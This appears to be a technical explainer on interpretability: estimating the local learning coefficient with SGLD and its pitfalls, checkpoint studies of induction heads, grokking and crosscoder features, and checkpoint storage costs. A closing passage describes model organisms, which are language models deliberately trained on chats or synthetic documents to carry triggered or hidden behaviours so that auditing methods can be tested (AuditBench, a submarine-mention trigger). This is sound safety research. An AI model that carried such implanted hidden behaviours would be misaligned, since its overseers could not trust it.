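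The LLC can also differ between solutions of the same architecture, which all have the same parameter count. When Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated LLC and raised test accuracy, even though most of the runs reached a training loss of zero.

The theory also predicts when a learner should prefer a more complex solution. With $n$ data points, Bayesian learning favours the solution with the smallest $nL + \lambda \log n$, where $L$ is the loss and $\lambda$ is the LLC. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 50. Bayesian learning favours the second only with more than about 43,000 data points. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the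 evidence for similar switches from simpler to more complex solutions in ordinary training is only empirical.

### The estimator and its sampler

Nobody can measure a volume in a billion dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead draw weight settings near $w^*$ and average their loss:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big)$$

Here $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ data points, and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. The draws follow a distribution with density proportional to

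$$\exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

The first term makes weights with low loss more likely to be sampled, and the second does the same for weights close to $w^*$, with $\gamma$ setting the strength of the second term. When moving away from $w^*$ in many directions raises the loss, even the weights most likely to be sampled have a noticeably higher loss than $w^*$, so the estimate is large.

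Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) produces the draws one after another:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big] + \sqrt{\eta}\;\xi_t$$

The gradient $\nabla L_B$ comes from a small batch of data, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\xi_t$ is a fresh vector of standard normal numbers. Each update is a training step with a pull back towards $w^*$ and random noise. The researcher runs a sequence of updates, called a chain, and averages the loss over all but the first part. That first part, called burn-in, is discarded because a chain that starts at $w^*$ needs time to spread out. Running several chains shows how much the result depends on the noise. Each update already computes the loss on its batch, so an estimate takes about as much compute as the same number of training steps.

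### A quadratic example at two temperatures

If the loss is exactly quadratic, there is no need to sample. Ji and colleagues give the estimate in terms of the curvatures $\mu_i$ in the different directions:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12 \sum_i \frac{n\beta\mu_i}{n\beta\mu_i + \gamma}$$

Suppose the curvatures are 100, 1 and 0. Two directions constrain the weights, so the true LLC is 1. With $\gamma = 100$, the three directions contribute:

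| Curvature | $n\beta = 10$ | $n\beta = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.455 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.455 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Estimate** | **0.500** | **0.954** |

At $n\beta = 100{,}000$ the estimate is 0.9995. When $n\beta$ is high enough, the estimate is about half the number of constrained directions. When $n\beta$ is low, each direction contributes about $n\beta\mu/2\gamma$, so the estimate mostly measures total curvature.

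According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), raising $n\beta$ reduces the bias, but the chain then moves less and its average is noisier. If $n\beta$ is too low, the chain can cross into the basin of a different solution, and the estimate is no longer local.

### Choosing the settings and checking the chains

A researcher makes these choices, roughly in this order:

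1. Choose the text, the loss and the weights that may move.
2. Set the inverse temperature. The theory recommends $\beta = 1/\log n$, which makes $n\beta$ about 636 for 5,475 scored tokens. Urdshals and colleagues couldn't get stable estimates from the recommended $\beta$ on Pythia models, and used $n\beta = 30$.
3. Set the localisation strength. Urdshals and colleagues used 300.
4. Set the step size, which has to be smaller for larger models. Theirs ran from 0.001 for 14 million parameters to 0.000003 for 6.9 billion.
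5. Set the number and length of the chains. They ran four chains, of 200 steps for small models and 100 for models of a billion parameters or more.
6. Repeat the estimate at nearby settings until it barely changes, then fix the settings before comparing checkpoints.

The last step can take most of the effort. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 for just five experiments, with chains of 400 to 2,000 steps. Estimates from different settings generally aren't comparable.

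The simplest sign that an estimate may be unreliable is a loss that keeps rising after burn-in, which means the chain is still spreading out. Ji and colleagues found this in 90.5% of the single-component runs they checked from a large SGLD sweep. Another sign is disagreement between chains. For their more careful runs, they required $\hat R$, a standard statistic that compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, to be below 1.01.

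A negative estimate can't be a true LLC. It usually means that the chain reached a lower loss than the one at $w^*$, so $w^*$ wasn't at a minimum. For example, with one weight, a curvature of 1, and $n\beta = \gamma = 100$, the estimate is 0.25 if the weight starts at its minimum and −1.25 if it starts 0.2 away. An estimate far above $d/2$ can't be a true LLC either, and suggests that the step size is too large.

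Drift is harder to notice because a chain can settle far from the trained model. To detect it, the researcher has to measure how far the weights have moved and whether the predictions have changed.

### Calibration on deep linear networks

The most direct way to check an LLC estimate is to compare it with the exact value, but exact values are known for few kinds of model. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finds the exact value for polynomials in two variables, which are far simpler than language models.

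Deep linear networks are the main exception. They multiply the input by several matrices with no nonlinear function in between, as in the $abx$ example. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for their LLC, which depends on the layer widths and the rank of the product of the matrices. Lau and colleagues' SGLD estimates agreed closely with the formula for networks with up to 100 million parameters.

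Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, turned this check into a benchmark for samplers. They generated random deep linear networks in four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters, and ran five samplers on them over a range of step sizes. Two of the samplers adapt the step size for each weight, as the optimisers RMSProp and Adam do.

Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate on average, many of its runs diverged. The two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked the networks by LLC more reliably. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp because its failures are easy to see. When the step is too large, its estimates jump to many times the maximum possible value and its loss spikes, whereas the Adam version gets worse gradually, without a clear signal.

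No theory explains why these samplers work. Most proofs that SGLD converges assume that the gradient grows no faster than the distance from the solution. Deep linear networks can violate this assumption. With $M$ layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree $2M$, so even with two layers the gradient can grow as the cube of the distance. These networks have no attention, normalisation or nonlinear functions, so a sampler's accuracy on them is weak evidence that it is accurate on transformers.

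### Compressibility in Pythia models

There is no known LLC to check against in a language model, so Urdshals and colleagues compared the estimates with something they could measure independently. Four of the five work at Timaeus, a research organisation that develops the method. They reasoned that if a model has a small low-loss region, a computer has to store its weights more precisely. For a model with $d$ weights, they derive that the number of bits per weight needed to keep the rise in loss below $\epsilon$ grows with the LLC roughly as

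$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

To test this, they used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to 90,000. They rounded every weight to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced values, and found the smallest number of values that kept the loss within 0.5 of the original. Over long stretches of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC ($R^2$ of at least 0.98).

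The fit is less impressive than it looks, partly because the researchers left out the checkpoints that didn't lie on the line. The LLC and the required precision also both rise during training, and plotting the precision against the training step gives similar curves, so almost any steadily growing quantity would correlate with the precision. Other kinds of compression gave weaker results. For example, when the researchers replaced weight matrices with low-rank approximations, the 6.9-billion-parameter model's compressibility levelled off late in training while its LLC kept rising.

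The absolute values are also implausibly low, with estimates in the hundreds for models with up to billions of parameters. Taken literally, an LLC of 500 in the largest model would mean that 0.00000007 bits per weight are enough. Urdshals and colleagues list unrealistic values among the method's serious problems. Their experiment is therefore some evidence that the estimate tracks complexity within one training run, but it doesn't validate the absolute values.

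### Estimates for one component at a time

To estimate the weight-refined LLC, the sampler varies only some of the weights, such as those in one attention head, and holds the rest fixed. Ji and colleagues report that earlier work used this measure to tell apart the roles of attention heads in models whose mechanisms were already known.

When components have overlapping functions, their refined LLCs don't sum to their joint LLC. In the $abx$ network, $a$ and $b$ each have an LLC of 1/2 when the other is fixed, but their joint LLC is also 1/2. Ji and colleagues measured a smaller gap in Pythia-1B, where the eight heads of the first layer had a joint estimate of 3.90, 5.8% less than the sum of their separate estimates.

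### The test on 144 components of Pythia-1B

In their bracket-matching study, Ji and colleagues compared measurements of this kind from all 154 checkpoints with a mechanism they had identified independently. By intervening on activations, they had found that 26 of the model's 144 heads and MLPs match brackets together.

Their loss was the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum. They counted a change to the weights only if it kept the divergence within 0.02, the accuracy within two percentage points and the usual loss within 0.1, and moved no weight matrix by more than half its typical size.

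The paper's headline result is a median rank correlation of 0.51 across the 144 components. Each correlation is between changes in a component's total curvature and changes in the effect of removing it, from one checkpoint to the next, controlling for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. Total curvature comes directly from the derivatives of the predictions, so the result isn't about SGLD estimates.

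It isn't mainly a result about individual components either. When the researchers replaced each component's own removal effect with the median effect across the model, the correlation was almost the same. They made the same comparison for two other measures:

| What they measured for each component | Correlation with its own removal effect | Correlation with the median removal effect |
|---|---|---|
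| Total curvature | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Quadratic LLC formula at a high $n\beta$ | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Effect of slightly scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The quadratic formula at a high $n\beta$ roughly counts constrained directions, and it carries information about particular components. But the correlation was only 0.09 for the 26 components that match brackets, compared with 0.47 for the others. Ji and colleagues suggest that a bracket-matching component becomes more important by having a larger effect along directions the loss already constrains, which doesn't change the count.

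Scaling a component's output did best, partly because removing the component is the same as scaling its output to zero. Scaling requires only write access to activations, so a researcher who wants to know which components matter can get a better answer without changing any weights.

At the final checkpoint, the team also estimated LLCs with a sampler that stays close to the trained weights. The estimates ranked the components similarly to removal, with a correlation of 0.64, but this fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. The estimates were almost interchangeable with total curvature, with a rank correlation of 0.997.

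### How much the estimate adds to curvature

The argument for using the LLC instead of curvature is that it also captures flat directions and directions where the loss rises as a fourth power or higher. Ji and colleagues found almost nothing of this kind within the region where Pythia-1B's predictions hold. At a small radius, the quadratic approximation matched the average loss to within 0.04%. At the highest inverse temperature they checked, the correction for higher powers was typically 0.03% of the estimate.

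The estimate for Pythia-1B also had no clear value to converge to. In the three-direction example, the estimate levels off at 1 because every direction either curves noticeably or doesn't curve at all, but Pythia-1B's curvatures run continuously from large to tiny. Between the higher temperature settings the researchers tried, each tenfold increase in $n\beta$ raised the quadratic estimate about fourfold, so the estimate depends heavily on the temperature.

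### Chains that leave the trained model behind

The team then tested whether SGLD chains stay near the trained weights. They ran two chains for each of five components and for the full model at each of four checkpoints, or 48 chains per group of settings. Before sampling, the full model's loss at the final checkpoint was 1.38.

| Settings | Median movement, relative to a typical weight | Chains that ended inside the region | Full model's loss at the final checkpoint |
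|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, step size 0.00001 | 3.0 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Standard, step size 0.0001 | 6.9 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| The team's own sweep, $n\beta = 1.77$ | 4.8 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Very strong localisation, $\gamma = 1{,}000{,}000$ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

The noise causes most of the movement. After 160 steps of size 0.00001, it has shifted each weight by about $\sqrt{160 \times 0.00001} = 0.04$, three times the size of a typical weight. In the third row, the model does about as badly as guessing uniformly, which would give a loss of 10.8.

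In the first row, the loss is below its starting value because the gradient steps fine-tuned the model on the small set of brackets. At least 21 of the 24 estimates at standard settings were therefore negative, and with the smaller step size and $n\beta = 636$ the median was −172. Strong localisation keeps the chains in place by overwhelming the loss gradient, so the draws hardly depend on the loss. Ji and colleagues conclude that a researcher has to impose the region explicitly rather than by tuning the chain.

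### What the method's developers can say in reply

A year before these results, Urdshals and colleagues had already acknowledged that the theory of SGLD has gaps, that estimates depend on the temperature for reasons nobody fully understands, and that absolute values may be biased. Hitchcock and Hoogland say that a central open question is what determines the region a chain explores.

They argue that relative values are still useful. If a researcher keeps the settings fixed and follows one model through training, the biases may affect every checkpoint in a similar way. They can also point out that the estimates agree with known values in deep linear networks, respond to training settings as expected and correlate with compressibility. Ji and colleagues tested plain SGLD, so the finding about drift may not fully apply to the RMSProp version that Urdshals and colleagues used.

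Some of Ji and colleagues' results support this defence. Their plain SGLD estimates tracked how well a linear probe could read the distance to the last unmatched bracket, which none of the local measures did. But fixed settings don't remove every bias, because weights change size during training and the same amount of noise disturbs small weights more. The correlation with the probe was 0.61 after controlling for loss and training time, and 0.46 after also controlling for weight size. On an easier task with two types of bracket, it fell to 0.24. There was almost no correlation from one checkpoint to the next.

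An SGLD estimate from a large model is therefore best read as a measure of how well the model withstands a particular, fairly large perturbation of its weights. It may reveal a slow trend, but it can't yet show when a mechanism formed, and calling it "the LLC" overstates what it measures. Ji and colleagues' evidence comes from one model and one artificial task, so it doesn't rule out better results from better samplers.

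### Susceptibilities

The same draws can also show how a component depends on the data. A susceptibility measures how the average excess loss from moving a component's weights would change if the data contained slightly more of one kind of text. Let $\varphi$ be that excess loss, and suppose the researcher changes the loss function from $L$ to $L + h\,\Delta L$, where $\Delta L$ is the loss on, say, legal text minus the loss on ordinary text. Then

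$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi]}{dh}\bigg|_{h=0} = -n\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varphi,\ \Delta L)$$

The researcher only has to record both losses for each draw and calculate their covariance, without retraining the model or drawing new samples with more legal text. If the draws that raise the ordinary loss raise the loss on legal text even more, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative. More legal text would then constrain the component more tightly. Susceptibilities need the same sampler as the LLC, so drifting chains can distort them in the same way.

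The largest models that Ji and colleagues cite from other research on LLCs and susceptibilities are Pythia-6.9B and a 9-billion-parameter reward model. A reward model scores another model's answers during training. Researchers used susceptibilities to reduce this one's biases.

### What a server-side job would involve

Estimating the LLC requires running the model with changed weights, because every sampling step computes the loss and its gradient with respect to the weights at a new point. Patching in a component's whole output doesn't avoid this, because producing that output still requires running the altered component.

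A researcher with hooks on every linear layer could run SGLD without having the weights. They would store the displacement from $w^*$, add its effect to each layer's output, and compute the weight gradient from the layer's input and the gradient at its output. But, as with parameter decomposition, the researcher could use these hooks to recover the weight matrices, and the displacement has as many entries as the model has weights.

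It's much simpler for the holder to run the chains. Urdshals and colleagues report that one estimate for Pythia-6.9B took about 3.5 hours on a single H200 GPU. The estimate used four chains of 100 steps, with 32 texts of 2,048 tokens per step, or about 26 million tokens in total. If GPU time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, an estimate for a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 16 GPU-hours. That would cost roughly $32 at about $2 per GPU-hour, the rate implied by Olmo 3's training costs.

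A study of 20 checkpoints, with 30 trial runs to choose the settings, would take about 800 GPU-hours and cost about $1,600. By comparison, training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 1.4 million GPU-hours. Studying components separately takes much more compute. Pythia-6.9B has 1,056 heads and MLPs, and estimating each one once would take about 3,700 GPU-hours per checkpoint if each estimate took as long as one for the full model. Ji and colleagues reduced this compute by storing the output of the layers before the component, since that output doesn't change.

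The results reveal very little about the weights. Each estimate comes with 400 batch losses, so the 50 estimates would return about 20,000 numbers from a model with billions of weights. The holder should generate the noise, because a researcher who chose its directions could learn the slope of the loss along each one.

Along with the estimate, the job should return the starting loss, the loss at every step, the distance the weights moved and the KL divergence from the original predictions, because an estimate can look reasonable even when the chain has moved far from the trained model.

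## Comparing checkpoints to see how a mechanism forms

An LLC estimate describes one set of weights. Researchers study how a mechanism formed by repeating a measurement at many checkpoints and looking for the point where the result changes. Some measure the LLC, while others track attention patterns, losses on chosen tokens or learned features.

### The procedure

A checkpoint study has five steps:

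1. Choose the checkpoints, with more of them early in training, when change is often fastest. Of the 18 Pythia checkpoints in *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024), eight come from the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps.
2. Choose at least one measure of the model's behaviour and one of its internal structure.
3. Find where the measures change. If a whole change falls between two checkpoints, add more checkpoints there.
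4. Intervene, either by removing the suspected component or by altering training so that the mechanism forms at a different time.
5. Repeat with other random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data.

Researchers can save compute by using quick measurements to choose which checkpoints to analyze in detail. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, first tracked grammar scores and the similarity of middle-layer activations across many checkpoints of three models with about a billion parameters. They then picked four checkpoints per model for analysis that takes more compute. Pythia-1B's grammar score rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, so three of its four checkpoints come from that period.

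### The sudden formation of induction heads

The best-known checkpoint study is about induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) analysed 34 transformers, with one training run each. For the small models, with one to six layers, they saved the weights every 50 steps, 200 times in all. For the larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters, they had about 15 checkpoints, each at twice the step number of the previous one.

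"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures behaviour by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, which reflects how well the model uses earlier text. It measures structure by how strongly each head attends, in repeated random text, to the token an induction head should copy.

In models with more than one layer, both measures rose abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The difference in loss went from under 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which appears repeatedly, but worse at "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" up to that point in the text.

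Two changes that happen together may have a common cause. For example, the models may have learned at that point to combine the outputs of several layers, which would enable other mechanisms as well as induction heads. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a head could form an induction pattern without help from an earlier layer. They mixed each token's key with the previous token's:

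$$k_j' = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With this change, one-layer models also learned to use earlier text, and two-layer models learned to do so sooner. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit from earlier text. The researchers did not run this test on their largest models, so the causal evidence covers only small ones.

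Later work partly explains when induction heads form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on a minimal copying task. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the weight space, and found that three of these account for the induction head. The training time before it appears grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

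### Progress before a network generalises

A network can make progress long before its test scores improve. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but does badly on new examples for a long time, then suddenly does well on them. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. Accuracy on the other pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

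Nanda and colleagues worked out that the trained network adds numbers the way a clock does, where nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. It turns each number into angles at five "key frequencies", and the score for a candidate answer $c$ is roughly a weighted sum of the terms

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

where $k$ runs over the key frequencies. Every term is largest when $c$ is the right answer.

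They used this to define two measures for earlier checkpoints. The restricted loss is computed using only the terms at the key frequencies in the network's output. The excluded loss is computed on the training examples with those terms removed.

| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss | What the network is doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High | Memorising the training examples |
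| 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat | Building the clock mechanism |
| 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly | Losing the memorised answers |

The mechanism therefore formed well before the test loss fell. The loss dropped suddenly when weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, removed the memorised answers.

But the researchers needed the finished network to identify the key frequencies, so these measures explain the jump only afterwards. The researchers say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen. Estimating the LLC doesn't require knowing the mechanism, and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reports that the LLC tracks the onset of generalisation in a two-layer network on the same kind of task.

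### Stages located with the LLC

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used the LLC to divide training into stages without deciding in advance what to look for. They trained a two-layer language model without MLPs, with about 3 million parameters, and estimated its LLC throughout training. They smoothed the curve and treated each plateau as the boundary between two stages. Then they looked for changes in the model during each stage:

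| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned to predict the next token from the current one alone |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common three- and four-token phrases and began to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads attended increasingly to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads became induction heads |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

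By examining the weights, Hoogland and colleagues found that the heads that would later work together began to write to and read from the same directions in the residual stream during the second stage. They say this happened before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. The gap may be small, since some first-layer heads began to attend more to the previous token during the same stage.

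The match between the LLC and the model's development is only a correlation. The researchers chose their other measures partly because earlier work had already described induction heads, and one of the five stages matched nothing they measured. They found similar stages with other random seeds, which makes coincidence less likely. Sampling chains drifted so far in Pythia-1B that the method probably wouldn't find equally clear stages in a large model.

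### Following features through training

Newer work tracks features, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to recognisable properties of the text. A sparse autoencoder finds features by learning to reconstruct activations from a few active units at a time. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to find when in training, and at what model sizes, features for particular subjects appear.

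Features are hard to match across checkpoints when researchers train a separate autoencoder on each one. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one set of features for several checkpoints at once, with a separate direction for each feature at each checkpoint.

Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders on three checkpoints at a time. For each feature, they estimated the effect $e_c$ of removing it on the model's preference for the grammatical verb at checkpoint $c$. They then calculated each checkpoint's share, $|e_c| / \sum_{c'} |e_{c'}|$. These are some of the results for Pythia-1B:

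| What the feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Compound nouns, mainly in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular word pieces mattered early, and more general grammatical ones mattered later. The shares are relative, so a share of 1.00 doesn't mean a feature had a large effect. With only three checkpoints, the researchers also can't tell when, within a span of 282 billion tokens, the compound-noun feature lost its role.

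Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) also used crosscoders in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. They found that most features begin to form around the same point in training, with more complex ones appearing later. They describe an early phase in which the model learns the statistics of the text, followed by one in which it learns features.

There is less evidence about post-training. Bayazit and colleagues cite earlier crosscoder studies that compared a base model with its post-trained version. This can identify new features, but not which stage of post-training introduced them. Olmo 3's releases include checkpoints from the separate stages, so researchers could use crosscoders to compare them.

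### What the final weights leave out

The two-by-three layer could reach the same final weights by different routes, and the model may have used a mechanism on one route that it never had on the other. Suppose a spam filter gives each message the score $s = a x_1 + b x_2$. Here $x_1$ is 1 if the message is in capitals, and $x_2$ is 1 if it contains a suspicious link. Both weights start at 0, and each training step corrects the score completely. Run A trains on three messages, and run B only on the last of them:

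| Training message | Weights $(a, b)$ in run A | Weights $(a, b)$ in run B |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Capitals, labelled spam | (1, 0) | – |
| Capitals, labelled not spam | (0, 0) | – |
| Link, labelled spam | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The two filters end up identical. But after its first training step, the filter from run A was flagging messages because they were in capitals, and only the checkpoint from that step records this.

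Nanda and colleagues' network similarly relied on memorised answers before replacing them. Removing everything outside the key frequencies from the final network's output cut its already tiny loss by 70%, so some other computation remained. It would be hard to infer from this remainder that the network had once depended on memorised answers. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) describes first-layer heads that help early in training but not at the end.

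A model can also lose abilities during training. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found that most of the small Pythia models they trained became less accurate between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Someone who tested only the final weights might conclude that these models had never been more accurate.

### How checkpoint studies go wrong

Checkpoints can be too far apart to show how a mechanism forms. After step 1,000, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens. If induction heads form in Pythia between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, only the checkpoint at step 2,000 falls in that window. Olsson and colleagues' small models had a checkpoint about every 50 million tokens, but their large models had only 15 checkpoints, which were also too far apart. They acknowledge that with so few checkpoints, two changes that appear at the same time are weaker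 evidence of a connection.

The choice of measure can also create a jump. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-token answer, and its accuracy on each token rises steadily from one checkpoint to the next:

| Accuracy per token | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer correct | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 100% |

A researcher who plotted only the second row would mistake steady improvement for a sudden new ability. Also plotting a continuous measure, such as the loss on each token, guards against this.

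A measure can also stay constant while the model changes. If the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.5 at the 50th token and from 2.6 to 2.1 at the 500th, the difference between the two stays at 0.4 even though the model has improved at both. For this reason, Olsson and colleagues warn that a constant score after the jump doesn't prove that the underlying mechanisms stopped changing.

The training schedule may also cause apparent transitions. Developers usually raise the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, during a warm-up and lower it later. In Olsson and colleagues' small models, the warm-up covered the first 1.5 billion tokens and overlapped with the transition, which took place between about 1 and 3 billion. But the models with mixed keys used the same schedule and changed at a different time, so the schedule alone can't have determined when the transition happened.

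A falling learning rate can also make a model appear to settle. Van der Wal and colleagues found that internal representations changed less from one checkpoint to the next after step 10,000. The learning rate was falling over the same period, so smaller weight updates may explain part of the slowdown.

Finally, one training run may not be typical. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine extra runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The broad phases of training came at similar times, but two of the 50 runs (including the originals) were outliers. Both were 410-million-parameter runs with sudden spikes in their loss.

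Runs that looked alike overall still gave different answers to some test questions. By the end of training, agreement on individual answers between runs of the same size was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A single run may therefore be enough to estimate when a broad phase begins, but claims about particular answers or components require several runs.

### What is public, and what storage would cost

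Pythia is still the standard resource for studying early training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 154 checkpoints for each model: the starting weights, ten from steps 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. They also released the training data in the exact order it was used. Among the older families they surveyed, GPT-Neo had at least 30 checkpoints per model, BLOOM had eight and OPT had two.

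| Release | Checkpoints available | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 154 per model, for models of up to 12 billion parameters | Early pretraining |
| PolyPythias | 154 per run, with ten runs at each of five sizes | Comparing seeds |
| Olmo 3 | Checkpoints from pretraining through post-training | Modern training with several stages |
| Qwen 3 32B | Final weights only | Studying the finished model |

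With closed models, outsiders can lose access even to versions that were once public. Michaelov and colleagues note that both GPT-3.5 versions from a well-known comparison are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the comparison. They know of no provider that guarantees continued access to old versions.

A large developer can afford to store many checkpoints. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, so 154 checkpoints take up 308 terabytes and cost about $6,200 a month to store, assuming a price of $20 per terabyte per month. Keeping only 18 checkpoints would take 36 terabytes and cost $720 a month. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, 154 checkpoints would take up about 10 terabytes and cost around $200 a month, a tiny fraction of the cost of training it.

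Checkpoints that allow training to resume are larger because they also store the optimiser's state. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. If the developer stores the weight and both averages at four bytes each, a trillion-parameter checkpoint takes up 12 terabytes, and 154 of them take up about 1,850 terabytes.

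### Which studies need old weights

Many checkpoint studies can work without copies of the old weights, as long as someone can still run them:

| Study | What it needs at each checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Loss at the 50th and 500th tokens, restricted and excluded loss | Outputs, including the full set of logits for the last two |
| Attention patterns, crosscoder training | Read access to activations |
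| Removing heads or features | Write access to activations |
| Bayazit and colleagues' estimates of a feature's effect | Activations and their gradients |
| Whether heads share directions, total size of the weights | Information in the weights |
| LLC | Runs at altered weights |

Changing the course of training takes more than comparing checkpoints, because it requires rerunning part of training. Biderman and colleagues changed most masculine pronouns in the data to feminine ones, then reran either the last 7% or the last 21% of training for Pythia models. The longer version covers about 30,000 steps and 63 billion tokens. The change reduced gender bias on the benchmark they targeted.

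An experiment like this needs the checkpoint, the data, the training code and the optimiser state. Without the optimiser state, a researcher could restart Adam's averages at zero, but the restart would itself alter the first updates. They would need a second run with the same restart and unchanged data to separate this effect from that of the changed data. Olsson and colleagues had to train new models from the beginning to test their mixed keys.

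### What a developer could record during training

Measurements taken during training could replace old weights when researchers know in advance what to measure. A developer could log losses at chosen positions, each head's attention scores on fixed texts, and summaries of the weights. The log would take up very little space, and outsiders could check it by repeating the measurements at a few saved checkpoints.

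Researchers can even use saved outputs to answer some questions that come up later. Nanda and colleagues needed only an old checkpoint's logits for all 12,769 pairs, about 1.4 million numbers, to calculate its restricted loss. A developer could have saved these logits before anyone knew about the key frequencies.

Activations take up far more storage than weights. Bayazit and colleagues trained each crosscoder on 400 million tokens. With Pythia-1B's width of 2,048 and two bytes per number, one layer's activations for that many tokens take up about 1.6 terabytes per checkpoint, while the model's weights take up only 2 gigabytes. Researchers can save that space by keeping the weights and running the model again when they need the activations.

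A log doesn't include the results of interventions that nobody had thought of when it was recorded, such as removing a head that later turns out to matter. It can still help a developer decide which checkpoints to keep. The developer could store recent checkpoints temporarily, then permanently keep those on either side of any sharp change in the log and delete some of the others.

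## Training a model to have a known property

Comparing two checkpoints shows that training changed a model, but nobody can check an explanation of the change without knowing what the training put there. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known property so that they can test whether a method finds it. If a method finds nothing in an ordinary model, it may have missed something, or there may have been nothing to find. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* that building two models with a known difference is much easier than working out an unknown one.

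Making a model organism always requires training, which produces new weights. The researcher may not need to have those weights to make the organism, but may need much more access to study it.

### Building the organism and its control

Researchers first choose a property they can score, usually a reaction and the situations that should trigger it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, for example, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained models to mention submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters.

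The training data can be chats in which the model shows the behaviour, or synthetic documents that describe it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used both. For each behaviour, they trained some models on 3,000 such chats mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour.

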